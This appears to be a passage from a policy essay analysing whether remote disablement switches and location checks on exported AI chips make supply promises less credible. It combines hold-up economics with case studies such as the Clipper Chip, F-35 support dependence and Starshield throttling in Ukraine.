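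Support for Chinese chipmakers therefore explains the most. It explains why China rejected two chips that domestic products could roughly match, why it allowed limited, conditional access to one they could not, and why it did so at that time. Security concerns probably explain why China was stricter about government work, and they may have been sincere there. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a state that fears losing access to American chips has a security reason to build up its own chipmakers even if it believes the American chips contain no backdoor.

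That fear did not depend on a backdoor. On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington issued its new rules on remote access, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Chinese companies had been receiving H200s for about three months. They kept the chips they had but could not count on getting more.

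## Whether built-in controls make access promises less credible

If the H200s that Chinese companies kept had needed a new operating licence every 90 days, Washington could have shut them all down by the middle of February 2027 just by not renewing. A buyer who knows this before signing a contract has some reason to trust the supplier less. The argument has three premises:

1. A promise of access is credible only if breaking it later would cost the supplier more than the supplier would gain.
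2. A remote control makes breaking the promise cheaper, faster and more selective.
3. The importer cannot stop the supplier from using the control.

If all three premises are true, a promise of access is worth less when the chip can be controlled remotely. How much less also matters, because an importer may still do well to rely on a weakened promise. The premises fit remote disablement (a "switch" from here on) much better than location checks, which can't stop a chip.

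### What the importer stands to lose

The danger is hold-up, as in the café example. To show how much an investor can lose, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine someone who installs a printing press for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so its owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim financial trouble and cut the rent to just above $3,500, and the owner will accept because the other offer is worse.

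The publisher has taken almost $2,000 a day. Klein and colleagues call this an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the part of an investment's earnings that the other side can take because the investor's next-best option is worth so much less. Without the second publisher, the owner's next-best option would be to move the press elsewhere, where it is worth $1,000 a day, and $3,000 a day would be at risk.

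For an importer of AI chips, the next-best option is to run the chips without the supplier's help. Ordinary chips allow this, at least for some years, but adding a switch that disables the chips unless their licence is renewed removes that option.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A data centre costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year after running costs for five years, leaving a profit of 50. At the end of the first year, the supplier may cut the importer off, with probability *q*. For simplicity, income counts equally in every year, and used chips have no resale value.

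If the cutoff stops the chips, the importer loses the remaining four years of income, worth 120:

expected profit = 50 − 120*q*

Building pays only when *q* is below 50/120, or about 42%.

Now suppose the chips have no switch, so a cutoff means only that the importer gets no new chips, updates or spare parts. If the old chips keep 80% of their value, the importer loses 24:

expected profit = 50 − 24*q*

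Even if the cutoff is certain, the importer still makes 26, so building pays at any *q*.

The supplier may prefer a threat to a cutoff. A switch would raise the largest concession it could demand for leaving the chips alone from 24 to 120. If it demanded 100, the importer would do better to agree, since it would lose 50 instead of 70. An importer that expected this might not build at all. Klein and colleagues expect investors in this position to commit less or to pay for standby equipment they would not otherwise need.

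Much depends on the 80% figure for the share of value that the chips keep. Without a switch, suppliers can already refuse updates, repairs and new sales, and if those measures are strong enough, a switch adds little to them. The table gives results for different shares.

| Share of remaining value the chips keep after a cutoff | Importer's loss | Building pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | Any value |
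| 60% | 48 | Any value |
| 40% | 72 | 69% |
| 20% | 96 | 52% |
| None, because of a switch | 120 | 42% |

A bank that runs much the same fraud checks every year might keep 80% or more. A company trying to match the largest training runs might keep only 20%, because its competitors would have moved on to newer chips. A switch would lower that company's limit from 52% to 42%, a modest change. The objection about existing levers is therefore a good one for companies at the frontier, but it is much weaker for banks, hospitals and armies, whose old chips would otherwise have stayed useful.

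### Would the supplier gain by breaking its word?

A test based only on what a supplier would gain or lose by breaking a promise may be too cynical, because states and companies keep many promises without making that calculation. The economist Oliver Williamson, in his 2009 Nobel lecture, accepts that most people do what they say most of the time. He expects trouble when circumstances change so much that one side would gain a great deal by abandoning the spirit of the agreement. Importers worry about the same situations. Ten years of uninterrupted service, though good evidence of how a supplier behaves in ordinary times, would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a war.

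A supplier can reassure its buyers by giving up the power to break its promise. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that textbooks list being sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since lenders would have only its word. Where no court can enforce a promise, the parties may have to remove the temptation to break it. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless for those purposes.

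Leaving the switch out of a chip works in a similar way. The supplier state gives up a power it might later want, but buyers have more reason to believe its promise of access. The chipmaker also gets some protection. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, which leaves a robber little reason to threaten the driver. Likewise, officials can't press Nvidia to use a switch that its chips don't have, though a government could still order the company to sign firmware that adds one.

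A supplier that insists on a remote off switch could reassure the importer by posting a hostage, which in economics means something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its promise. Williamson, who wrote about hostages in 1983, later listed them with audits and private dispute settlement as ways to reassure a partner. Hostages can also compensate the victim of a broken promise and signal the intentions of whoever posts them, and the survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting* covers both effects.

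In the invented example, suppose the supplier state deposits 70 with a bank in a neutral country, which must pay it to the importer if the chips stop. A cutoff then costs the importer 50 instead of 120. The importer would break even if a cutoff were certain, so it could safely build. The hard part would be finding a bank that Washington could not pressure into keeping the money.

The power to disable chips could also be mutual. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing power through some kind of operating licence. They would not expect anyone to use this power regularly, but it would be meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage over those ahead. Each bloc would have to behave well because the others could disable its computers.

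An importer that accepted chips with an American-controlled off switch on the usual terms would give the United States leverage over it without getting a similar switch over American data centres in return.

### Is a switch cheaper to use?

A switch clearly makes a cutoff faster. It is harder to say whether it also makes one cheaper for the supplier.

One reason to think built-in controls make access promises less credible is that they allow small penalties. Schelling observes that a threat to end all foreign aid may be so painful to both sides that the recipient doesn't believe it. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the donor can carry it out a few times to prove the point without much damage. He also says that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. A supplier that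 could throttle chips might slow an importer's data centres by 5%, then by 10%, until the importer changed some policy, without ever needing to do anything as drastic as an embargo.

On the other hand, a supplier that used the switch against one buyer would alarm all the others. Klein and colleagues think the fear of losing future business does much to keep traders honest where lawsuits are slow and expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier earns 20 from each importer every five years. Winning a concession worth 60 would leave the supplier worse off if it drove away more than three importers for five years.

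In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) study networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs, such as the messaging system banks use for international payments. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The more a state exploits this power, the more others will try to escape it. They consider the loss of allies the most serious danger for the United States, because its allies in Western Europe are the states most able to control important hubs or build their own. This applies well to AI chips, since the Netherlands supplies the machines used to make them.

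Fear for its reputation restrains a supplier only if other buyers find out what it did. Schelling argues that a party can stake its reputation only on conduct that others can see. Other buyers would hear if a country's banks stopped working, but they might never learn of a private warning to its finance minister. The supplier could also disguise its actions. Klein and colleagues describe how a printing press owner who wants more money could invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs that a publisher would struggle to disprove. An official could similarly blame a deliberate month-long delay in renewing licences on a software fault.

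Nvidia would also bear most of the lost sales, while the US government would get the concession. The US government receives a payment from H200 sales to China, which gives it some financial stake in Nvidia's exports, but a much smaller one than Nvidia's. A chipmaker's fear for its reputation is therefore not enough to reassure an importer about what the chipmaker's government will do.

A switch that can disable chips selectively could help an honest importer. If BIS could have disabled diverted chips one by one, it might have done so instead of imposing its November licence requirements on five whole countries.

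But this would have to reduce the honest importer's risk a great deal to leave it better off. In the example, the importer loses 24 in a broad cutoff if its chips have no switch, and 120 in a cutoff if they do, five times as much. If the chance of a broad cutoff was 10% without the switch, the importer gains from having one only if the chance of its chips being disabled is below 2%. That is possible for a company with excellent records in a country on good terms with Washington. But officials may use a penalty more often when it causes them less trouble, and a state that acquires a narrow tool can keep its broad ones.

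The risk that an existing switch poses to an importer depends partly on the law. Farrell and Newman point out that a state needs suitable laws and agencies, as well as control of a hub, to use that hub against others. The United States, for example, could collect huge amounts of data through American internet companies but lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other states off. No American law currently requires AI chips to have an operating licence. But the absence of such a law is less reassuring than the absence of a switch, because BIS can bring a new rule into force on the day it publishes it, whereas putting a new mechanism into chips and getting them to customers takes much longer.

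### What the importer can do about it

An importer can unplug its chips, but that defeats only a shutdown command. It can also commit its money in stages. Schelling gives the example of two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they alternate small gifts instead, neither risks more than one gift at a time, and each can see that the other is keeping the bargain.

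The importer in the example could build half of its data centre now and half after a year. If the cutoff comes at the end of the first year, it loses 35 instead of 70. However, building in stages delays half of its income by a year, and the protection ends once the second half is running, so a supplier that wanted to do the most damage would wait until then.

Some importers could retaliate. The US government would think hard before disabling chips in the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC, because American chipmakers depend on both companies. Few other importers have anything comparable to withhold, so the premise that the importer can't stop the supplier is true of most countries.

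The supplier could promise to use the switch only against smugglers. Williamson examined a similar promise, in which a firm that buys one of its suppliers agrees to intervene only when doing so would produce a gain, and to share that gain fairly. He concludes that such a promise is not self-enforcing, partly because the new owner controls the accounts and can misreport events in its own favour. Similarly, if the United States promised to disable only smuggled chips, its own officials would decide which chips counted as smuggled. An importer whose location checks failed because of a slow network would want someone other than those officials to hear its case.

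### Accepting a control to get more chips

The best argument for built-in controls is that importers may not get the chips without them, and a guarantee that chips will keep working is no use to a country that can't buy any. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, the policy arm of the Center for AI Safety, makes this case. It argues that BIS must currently choose between broad restrictions, which hinder smuggling but push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which lets smugglers take a large share. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

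If BIS could tell which buyers still had their chips, it could concentrate on the ones that didn't and approve more sales to everyone else. CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would prove where the chips were, so the government would not have to track them itself. The bill's sponsors also hope for more sales. In its text, as Ripon Advance summarises it, they foresee more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners.

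O'Gara and colleagues see a benefit for countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. They add that the prospect of gaining customers might give chipmakers a reason to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that Washington will trade access for information. The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies depends on reporting by the seller, and H200 sales to China required laboratory tests. But nationality clearly mattered to the exemption, and the H200 shipments lasted only about three months. The bill does not guarantee any extra exports, so an importer that accepts controls in the hope of larger shipments is relying on another promise of access from the same government.

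Even so, the possible gain is large enough to change the answer. Suppose that an importer in the example has a 90% chance of getting an export licence if the chips have a switch and a 40% chance if they don't. If BIS refuses, the importer builds nothing and earns nothing. Its expected profits are:

with a switch: 0.9 × (50 − 120*q*)

without a switch: 0.4 × (50 − 24*q*)

The importer can expect the same amount with or without the switch when *q* is about 25%, and it should prefer the switch when *q* is lower. For example, at a *q* of 10%, it can expect 34 with the switch and 19 without.

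This calculation assumes that a cutoff is equally likely with or without a switch, but a sceptical importer would deny that. If having a switch tempts the supplier to use it, *q* will be higher with one. The table shows how far *q* can rise before the importer should refuse.

| Chance of a cutoff without a switch | Accept the switch if the chance with it is below | Largest increase worth accepting |
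|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.6% | 4.7 times |
| 10% | 24.0% | 2.4 times |
| 20% | 24.9% | 1.2 times |

The highest risk of being cut off that an importer should accept barely changes with the risk it starts from, so the more it already distrusts the supplier, the less extra temptation to cut access it can accept. An importer that starts with a 5% risk could see the switch raise it to 20% and still gain from the better chance of a licence. One that starts at 20% should refuse if the switch raises the risk to 25%.

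A buyer with an alternative can accept less risk. If the importer could earn a profit of 10 by building with Chinese chips whenever BIS refused, the original limit of 25% would fall to about 20%. For now this alternative is often unavailable. CAIS Action Fund, whose figures appear to date from 2025, puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. The Fund uses these figures to show that China needs American chips, but with a shortfall that large, other countries would probably struggle to buy many Chinese ones.

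The bill's supporters argue that location verification will win more exports, but in this example the gain comes from a switch. If a location check alone can provide most of that gain, an importer has much less reason to accept a switch. Suppose a location check would raise the chance of a licence from 40% to 80%, and a switch would raise it to 90%. With the same chance of a cutoff in both cases, the last ten percentage points are worth the risk of having its chips disabled only if that chance is below about 6%.

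### Why location checks fare better

A location check leaves the chips running, so the importer's loss from a cutoff stays at 24. If the importer accepts the check, it has an 80% chance of a licence and can expect at least 20.8, even if a cutoff is certain to follow. If it refuses, its chance of a licence is only 40% and it can expect at most 20, even if a cutoff is impossible. On these numbers, the importer should accept the check however little it trusts the supplier. This holds as long as the check raises the chance of a licence to at least 77%.

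The sums leave out what the supplier learns. Farrell and Newman describe a panopticon effect, in which a state uses its authority over a hub to watch what passes through it. This knowledge can later help the state cut others off. When Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

A registry of every importer's chips would similarly show Washington which countries depended most on the chips and would suffer most if refused more. A timing check alone would reveal much less.

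The calculation also assumes that a location check remains only a check. Farrell and Newman observe that businesses build centralised networks for efficiency, and that states later find other uses for them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has already gone from an optional tool to a requirement for foreign neoclouds. If there were a one in five chance that an update would turn a location check into a lock before any cutoff, the expected loss from a cutoff would rise from 24 to about 43. Building would still be worthwhile at any *q*, but by a much smaller margin.

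Checking a chip's location does not require the ability to disable it, so an importer can reasonably agree to location checks and refuse remote disablement. Aarne and Petrie describe international agreements in which chips would help prove that states were following shared rules but could not enforce those rules. States would respond to violations in other ways, for example by ceasing to comply themselves.

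### An ally, a non-aligned buyer and a rival

The same switch can be a good deal for one country and a very bad one for another. The table illustrates this using the data centre from the example, with invented probabilities for three kinds of buyer.

| Buyer | Chance of a licence without a switch | Chance of a licence with a switch | Chance of a cutoff without a switch | Accept the switch if the chance of a cutoff with it is below |
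|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 90% | 95% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Non-aligned buyer | 40% | 90% | 10% | 24% |
| Rival | 5% | 30% | 50% | 36% |

An ally can already buy almost all the chips it wants, so accepting a switch gains it very little. Even an increase in the risk of a cutoff from 2% to 3% is enough to make the switch a bad deal. The ally's government might believe that Washington would never use a switch against a friend. If that is true, the switch is of little use to Washington either, and demanding one would cause needless resentment. A location check is a smaller imposition, and an ally might accept one to help catch smugglers who use its territory, especially if its defence ministry could keep its own sites out of the registry.

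Non-aligned buyers such as Malaysia and Brazil have the most to gain from built-in controls, because a location check directly addresses Washington's fear that chips will be diverted. These buyers should offer the check first. If Washington also insisted on a remote off switch, they might still benefit overall, but they could do little to retaliate if the supplier abused its power. They would therefore have good reason to ask for something in return, such as compensation held abroad or an independent hearing before anyone disabled their chips.

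A location check helps a rival much less. Washington wants to know whether chips in Malaysia have gone to China, but it already knows where the H200s it licensed for China are supposed to be. It still worries about who uses them and for what, and timing a chip's replies doesn't reveal that. A remote off switch might make Washington more willing to sell, since Washington could disable the chips in a crisis, but that same power would make the rival less willing to buy. With a 50% chance of a cutoff, the rival would lose 10 on average by building a data centre on chips with a switch, so it should turn down the licence.

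An importer could still buy some of these chips for work that pays for itself within a few months, before a cutoff is likely. It should then offer only what it would pay to rent them for that period.

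## How buyers have responded to controls held by suppliers

If built-in controls make promises of access less believable, buyers who learn of such a control are likely to pay less, ask for protection or buy elsewhere. Buyers of telephones, fighter jets and satellite links have faced this situation, and their responses depended heavily on whether they could buy elsewhere.

### The Clipper Chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, Nvidia's main cautionary example, in April 1993 and did not hide the government's access to encrypted telephone calls. The access worked like this:

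1. Each chip had its own secret key. Two federal agencies each held half of it, so that neither could use it alone.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call.
3. An investigator with legal authority could read the serial number, collect both halves of the chip's secret key and decrypt the call.

A receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the block of data that gave the government access passed a 16-bit check. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could try random blocks until one passed. This takes 2^16 (65,536) attempts on average, or roughly 42 minutes at about 38 milliseconds each. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the government could not read it.

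Nvidia describes the Clipper chip's flaws as a way for malicious parties to tamper with the system, but Blaze's attack let the chip's owner escape the government's control. A similar flaw in an operating licence would let smuggled AI chips run without the restrictions that honest importers would still face.

AT&T built the Clipper Chip into a secure telephone, and the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of them, but few private customers bought one. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the scheme. To encourage sales, the administration offered easier export licences for products with the chip than for other strong encryption, much as the Chip Security Act's sponsors hope that location checks will lead to larger shipments. But a foreign company had little reason to buy a telephone when two American agencies held its keys. The government gave up on the chip within a few years,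 and in 2000 it let companies export strong encryption widely without depositing keys.

Buyers rejected the Clipper chip even though there is no public record of investigators misusing its keys. This is good evidence that disclosure and legal safeguards may not be enough to win buyers' trust. Splitting the key between two agencies protected Americans from a rogue official but did little for foreigners, since both agencies answered to the same government. An operating licence that needed signatures from two offices in Washington would have the same limitation.

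However, an importer that refuses American AI chips gives up much more than people who refused the Clipper Chip did. Anyone could keep using an ordinary telephone, and people who wanted encrypted email could download PGP, a free program released in 1991.

### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. According to the report, American officials had raised concerns about an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials, and ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down. ASML and TSMC declined to comment, and nobody is known to have disabled a machine this way.

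TSMC kept buying the machines. A week before the report, TSMC executive Kevin Zhang had publicly complained about the price of ASML's next generation of EUV equipment.

TSMC may welcome this control. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. A switch that could disable the machines after an invasion makes Taiwan slightly less tempting to invade, which helps TSMC. The risk is that the Dutch government, perhaps under American pressure, might use the same switch in a trade dispute.

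TSMC has no other supplier, so its silence doesn't show that it considers this risk small. But TSMC already depends on ASML's engineers and spare parts, so the switch mainly makes a cutoff faster. ASML also depends on TSMC as one of its largest customers. Few importers of AI chips are that important to Nvidia, let alone to the US government.

### The F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025 the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. European politicians then asked whether Washington could ground their F-35s, the American stealth fighters that many of their air forces fly. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch in the jets was more than a rumour. He offered no proof, and said it would be easier to ground the jets through their mission-planning software.

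The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that "there is no kill switch". Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block its jets from outside.

No public evidence contradicts these denials, but they address only the fear of a literal kill switch. F-35 operators rely on a shared, American-managed supply of spare parts. Most also depend on American facilities for mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) calls this operational control without a kill switch. An air force cut off from American support could still fly its F-35s, but fewer would work each month and their mission data would become increasingly outdated.

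Making parts for US fighter jets has not given European countries control over the aircraft. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) notes that these countries manufacture components and assemble and maintain jets, while the core source code and propulsion systems stay under American control. A Chinese military outlet has an obvious interest in making this point, but the division of work it describes is real.

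Countries that had not yet bought the F-35 were freer to act on their doubts. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, cited American unpredictability when a newspaper asked him about buying it. Spain ruled it out in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft, though it also had an industrial reason because it helps build the Eurofighter. Canada, which had committed money for only the first 16 of 88 planned jets, ordered a review.

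Most existing F-35 customers stayed with the jet. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing it, because he could imagine Washington using its control over the jets to demand Greenland. Denmark nevertheless announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more. Belgium and Britain also decided to expand their fleets that year. A country that already has trained pilots, hangars and a first batch of jets would have to pay for much of this again if it switched to another aircraft.

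Even so, existing customers have won changes. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, reported from US Defense Department documents that two partner countries had threatened to leave because the jet's logistics system sent information about each air force's operations back to the United States. The programme responded by developing software that would let countries hold back sensitive data. This is an encouraging precedent for importers that object to a registry of chip locations, although a single chip buyer has less influence than a partner that helped pay for a fighter's development.

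Washington has openly used its power to refuse delivery. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for accepting Russian S-400 air defence systems, and withheld jets Turkey had already paid for. On 1 December 2026 Trump said Turkey would get the F-35 after all, because it had told Washington it was getting rid of the S-400s (Aviation Week, *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey*, 2026). The United States seems to have won this concession without a kill switch, but it took more than seven years.

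*F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin* (Makas, 2026) reports that European unease about the F-35 returned in November 2026 because of trouble with a different American system in Ukraine.

### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

SpaceX runs two satellite communication services. Starlink is commercial, and Ukraine uses it for battlefield communications and logistics. Starshield is for governments and armed forces. Ravid (2026) explains in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government and uses it to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian attack drones.

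Ukraine had known for years that SpaceX could limit its service. In 2022 Starlink did not work near occupied Crimea when Ukraine needed it for a naval attack. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, denied switching it off, saying that the company "did not deactivate anything" because it had never activated service there, according to Fortune (2023). Either way, the attack failed. Defense One (2023) reported that by that November, Ukrainian officials were already looking for alternatives to SpaceX.

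SpaceX has also used its control on Ukraine's behalf. In February 2026 it agreed with Kyiv to deactivate terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with one of two Ukrainian systems (Kolomychenko, 2026). The aim was to cut off Russian troops who were using Starlink without permission. Supporters of licensing want to disable smuggled AI chips in much the same way. Ukraine, the importer, wanted SpaceX to use its control, and registration with the Ukrainian government's own systems determined which users counted as legitimate.

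Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved fast. *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (CBS News, 2026) reports that drones stopped in mid-flight and fell. By 15 October the terminals were working again at speeds of up to 160 km/h. Ordinary Starlink has about the same limit (Mukhina, 2026, *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government*), so Ukraine had lost one of the main benefits of the military version. Zelensky said that full speed had returned on 24 October.

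A Reuters report by Banco and Slattery, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), attributed the limit on Ukraine's Starshield service to a White House order. Its sources were two American officials and one Western official, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A senior American official denied that Trump had personally asked for the limit, and the White House called the disruption a technical malfunction. Musk instead said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on speed, The Straits Times reported.

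The limit was more likely deliberate than accidental. A mistake is possible, since applying the commercial settings to military terminals would have caused a limit of about 160 km/h. But correcting a wrong setting shouldn't take ten days, and a mistake is hard to reconcile with what the three officials told Reuters. If the limit was deliberate, it would be a fairly clear example of hold-up, because it came while Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

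The evidence for a second episode, in November 2026, is weaker. On 12 November Zelensky reported "systematic speed restrictions" along the whole front line. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions had affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that every mission was failing by the third. Zelensky noted that the restrictions had begun shortly before two American envoys met Vladimir Putin in Moscow.

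EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine's Reported Starshield Limits* (2026) quotes SpaceX's reply, "This is false. There has been no change," and adds that Trump said he hadn't heard of any restrictions. On 18 November Musk denied that Ukraine used Starshield at all, according to h.ua's *Маск назвав неправдивими заяви Зеленського про використання Україною Starshield* (2026). He said that Starlink was a civilian system, not meant for offensive drone operations, and that SpaceX had never switched it off for Ukraine.

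That last denial fits poorly with Ravid's account of the agreement with the US government, and with the White House's explanation in October, which depended on Ukraine having a Starshield service that could malfunction. Musk may have meant that some Ukrainian drones were using civilian terminals. The standing speed limit on those terminals would then explain both the failures and SpaceX's claim that nothing had changed. Outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened without records of the settings and connections. Democratic senators wrote to SpaceX on 13 November asking for such records and for the names of anyone who had authorised restrictions.

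The dispute is a warning to importers, because a president, a company and two governments have argued in public for weeks about whether a throttle was on. A chip importer would be in a better position if its chips recorded every command or refusal that slowed them, in a log that the importer could read and the supplier could not alter.

### Ukraine's search for alternatives

Ukraine could not easily change suppliers. Its terminals use proprietary technology and can't connect to OneWeb, the only large European satellite network of this kind, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them. Averre (2026) adds in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that OneWeb's terminals can cost $10,000 and that even the backpack version weighs about nine kilograms. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², would have 348 satellites, but the first are not due to launch until 2029.

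Ukraine has therefore kept using SpaceX while investing in substitutes. Four days before the October disruption ended, Canada's CA$2.3 billion contract with the satellite company Telesat was already attracting attention as a possible backup (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*). On 22 October Ukraine's defence ministry signed an agreement with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia to explore a separate network. On 27 October a Ukrainian company and its Danish partner announced a successful test of the first satellite for a network that Ukraine would control, though a SpaceX rocket had carried the satellite into orbit.

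Ukraine also has some military workarounds for Starlink. Its forces used their own communication system to send video from drones when they attacked the Crimean Bridge, h.ua reports, citing *The Times*. By December, Ukraine's NATO allies wanted alternatives too, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026).

Unlike an ordinary AI chip, a satellite link is a service that the operator has to keep providing. Ukraine owned the terminals, but they were of little use without the network. A chip on 90-day operating licences would make its owner similarly dependent on the supplier, though the owner would usually have some weeks to prepare if the supplier stopped renewing them.

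### Farm machines and buses

A supplier's remote control over a machine can protect the owner when the supplier and owner want the same thing. In 2022 Russian troops looted about $5 million worth of John Deere machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it was taken more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely, CNN reported. The dealer didn't get the machines back, but the thieves couldn't drive them. But American farmers had complained for years that Deere's control over its software stopped them from repairing their own tractors.

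In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, away from outside signals. It found that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power systems over the mobile network to update software, and so could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates this way. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access. It kept its Chinese buses, and planned to work on firewalls and set stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter could respond this way because it was able to isolate a bus and examine its connections, which is much easier than finding a hidden switch inside a processor.

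### The Pentagon as a worried buyer

The US government has itself objected to a supplier's control over a product. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let the Pentagon use it but kept contract terms forbidding "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March he formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

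On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

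The Pentagon treated Anthropic's ability to disable or alter Claude during an operation, along with a disagreement about acceptable uses, as sufficient reason to remove the product. It did not wait for Anthropic to use that ability. A foreign defence ministry could make the same argument to Washington about chips that need an American operating licence.

The case is less useful as evidence of what worried buyers usually do, because the Pentagon may have had other motives. It was in a public dispute with Anthropic, and a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic (2026) points out in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on different statutes, so the rulings can coexist. The Pentagon could also buy AI models from Anthropic's American competitors, an easy alternative that most chip importers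 don't have.

### Which buyers could leave

| Case | Did the supplier have control? | Had it told the public? | Did it use the control against the buyer? | Could the buyer go elsewhere? | What the buyer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper Chip | Yes | Yes | No known case | Easily | Refused to buy |
| ASML in Taiwan | Reportedly | No | No | No | Kept buying |
| F-35 | No evidence of a switch, but strong control over support | Support arrangements yes | Washington withheld Turkey's jets | At high cost | Existing users mostly stayed; some others bought European |
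| Starshield | Yes | In general terms | Probably in October 2026; disputed in November | Not for years | Kept using it and funded substitutes |
| Looted farm machines | Yes | Broadly | No, against thieves | Yes | No known change |
| Norwegian buses | Access that could allow it | Ruter published its findings | No | Yes, for new buses | Tightened rules for future purchases |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The Pentagon and the court thought so | Contract limits yes | Not shown | Yes | Ordered its removal |

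The buyers that rejected the product entirely, in the Clipper and Anthropic cases, had good alternatives. Buyers without alternatives kept buying, so continued sales are poor evidence of trust. Denmark bought more F-35s after a senior politician had publicly warned against relying on them. If importers accept chips with a remote off switch because they have no alternative, American officials might wrongly conclude that they don't mind the switch.

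Spending on alternatives is better evidence of distrust, because a buyer that fully trusted its supplier would have less reason to pay for a second system. Klein and colleagues' theory of hold-up predicts this kind of standby investment, and Ukraine and its allies are now making it. The damage to a supplier state from using a control may therefore appear years later, once the substitutes work.

The effect of a switch is harder to separate from the effect of an unreliable government. European air forces had depended on American software and parts for their jets for years before March 2025. They became alarmed then because Washington had just withheld help from Ukraine, not because anyone had found anything new in the jets. This suggests that buyers fear a control mainly when they already doubt the government behind it. A technical guarantee could still help, since it would matter most when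 political trust was low.

News coverage also distorts the sample. Newspapers write about controls that frighten people, and rarely about controls that buyers accept without complaint. Seven cases chosen this way can show how buyers may react, but not how often they react that way.

### What chip importers outside China have said

The governments of the Gulf states, Malaysia, India and Europe have said a lot about their access to AI chips but very little about controls inside them. None of them is known to have officially objected to location verification or demanded a guarantee against remote disablement.

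This silence is weak evidence of consent. No American law requires either feature yet, and Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is only days old. A government waiting for an export licence also has good reason to keep its complaints private. The deals these governments have signed are better evidence, because they show what importers will accept in return for chips.

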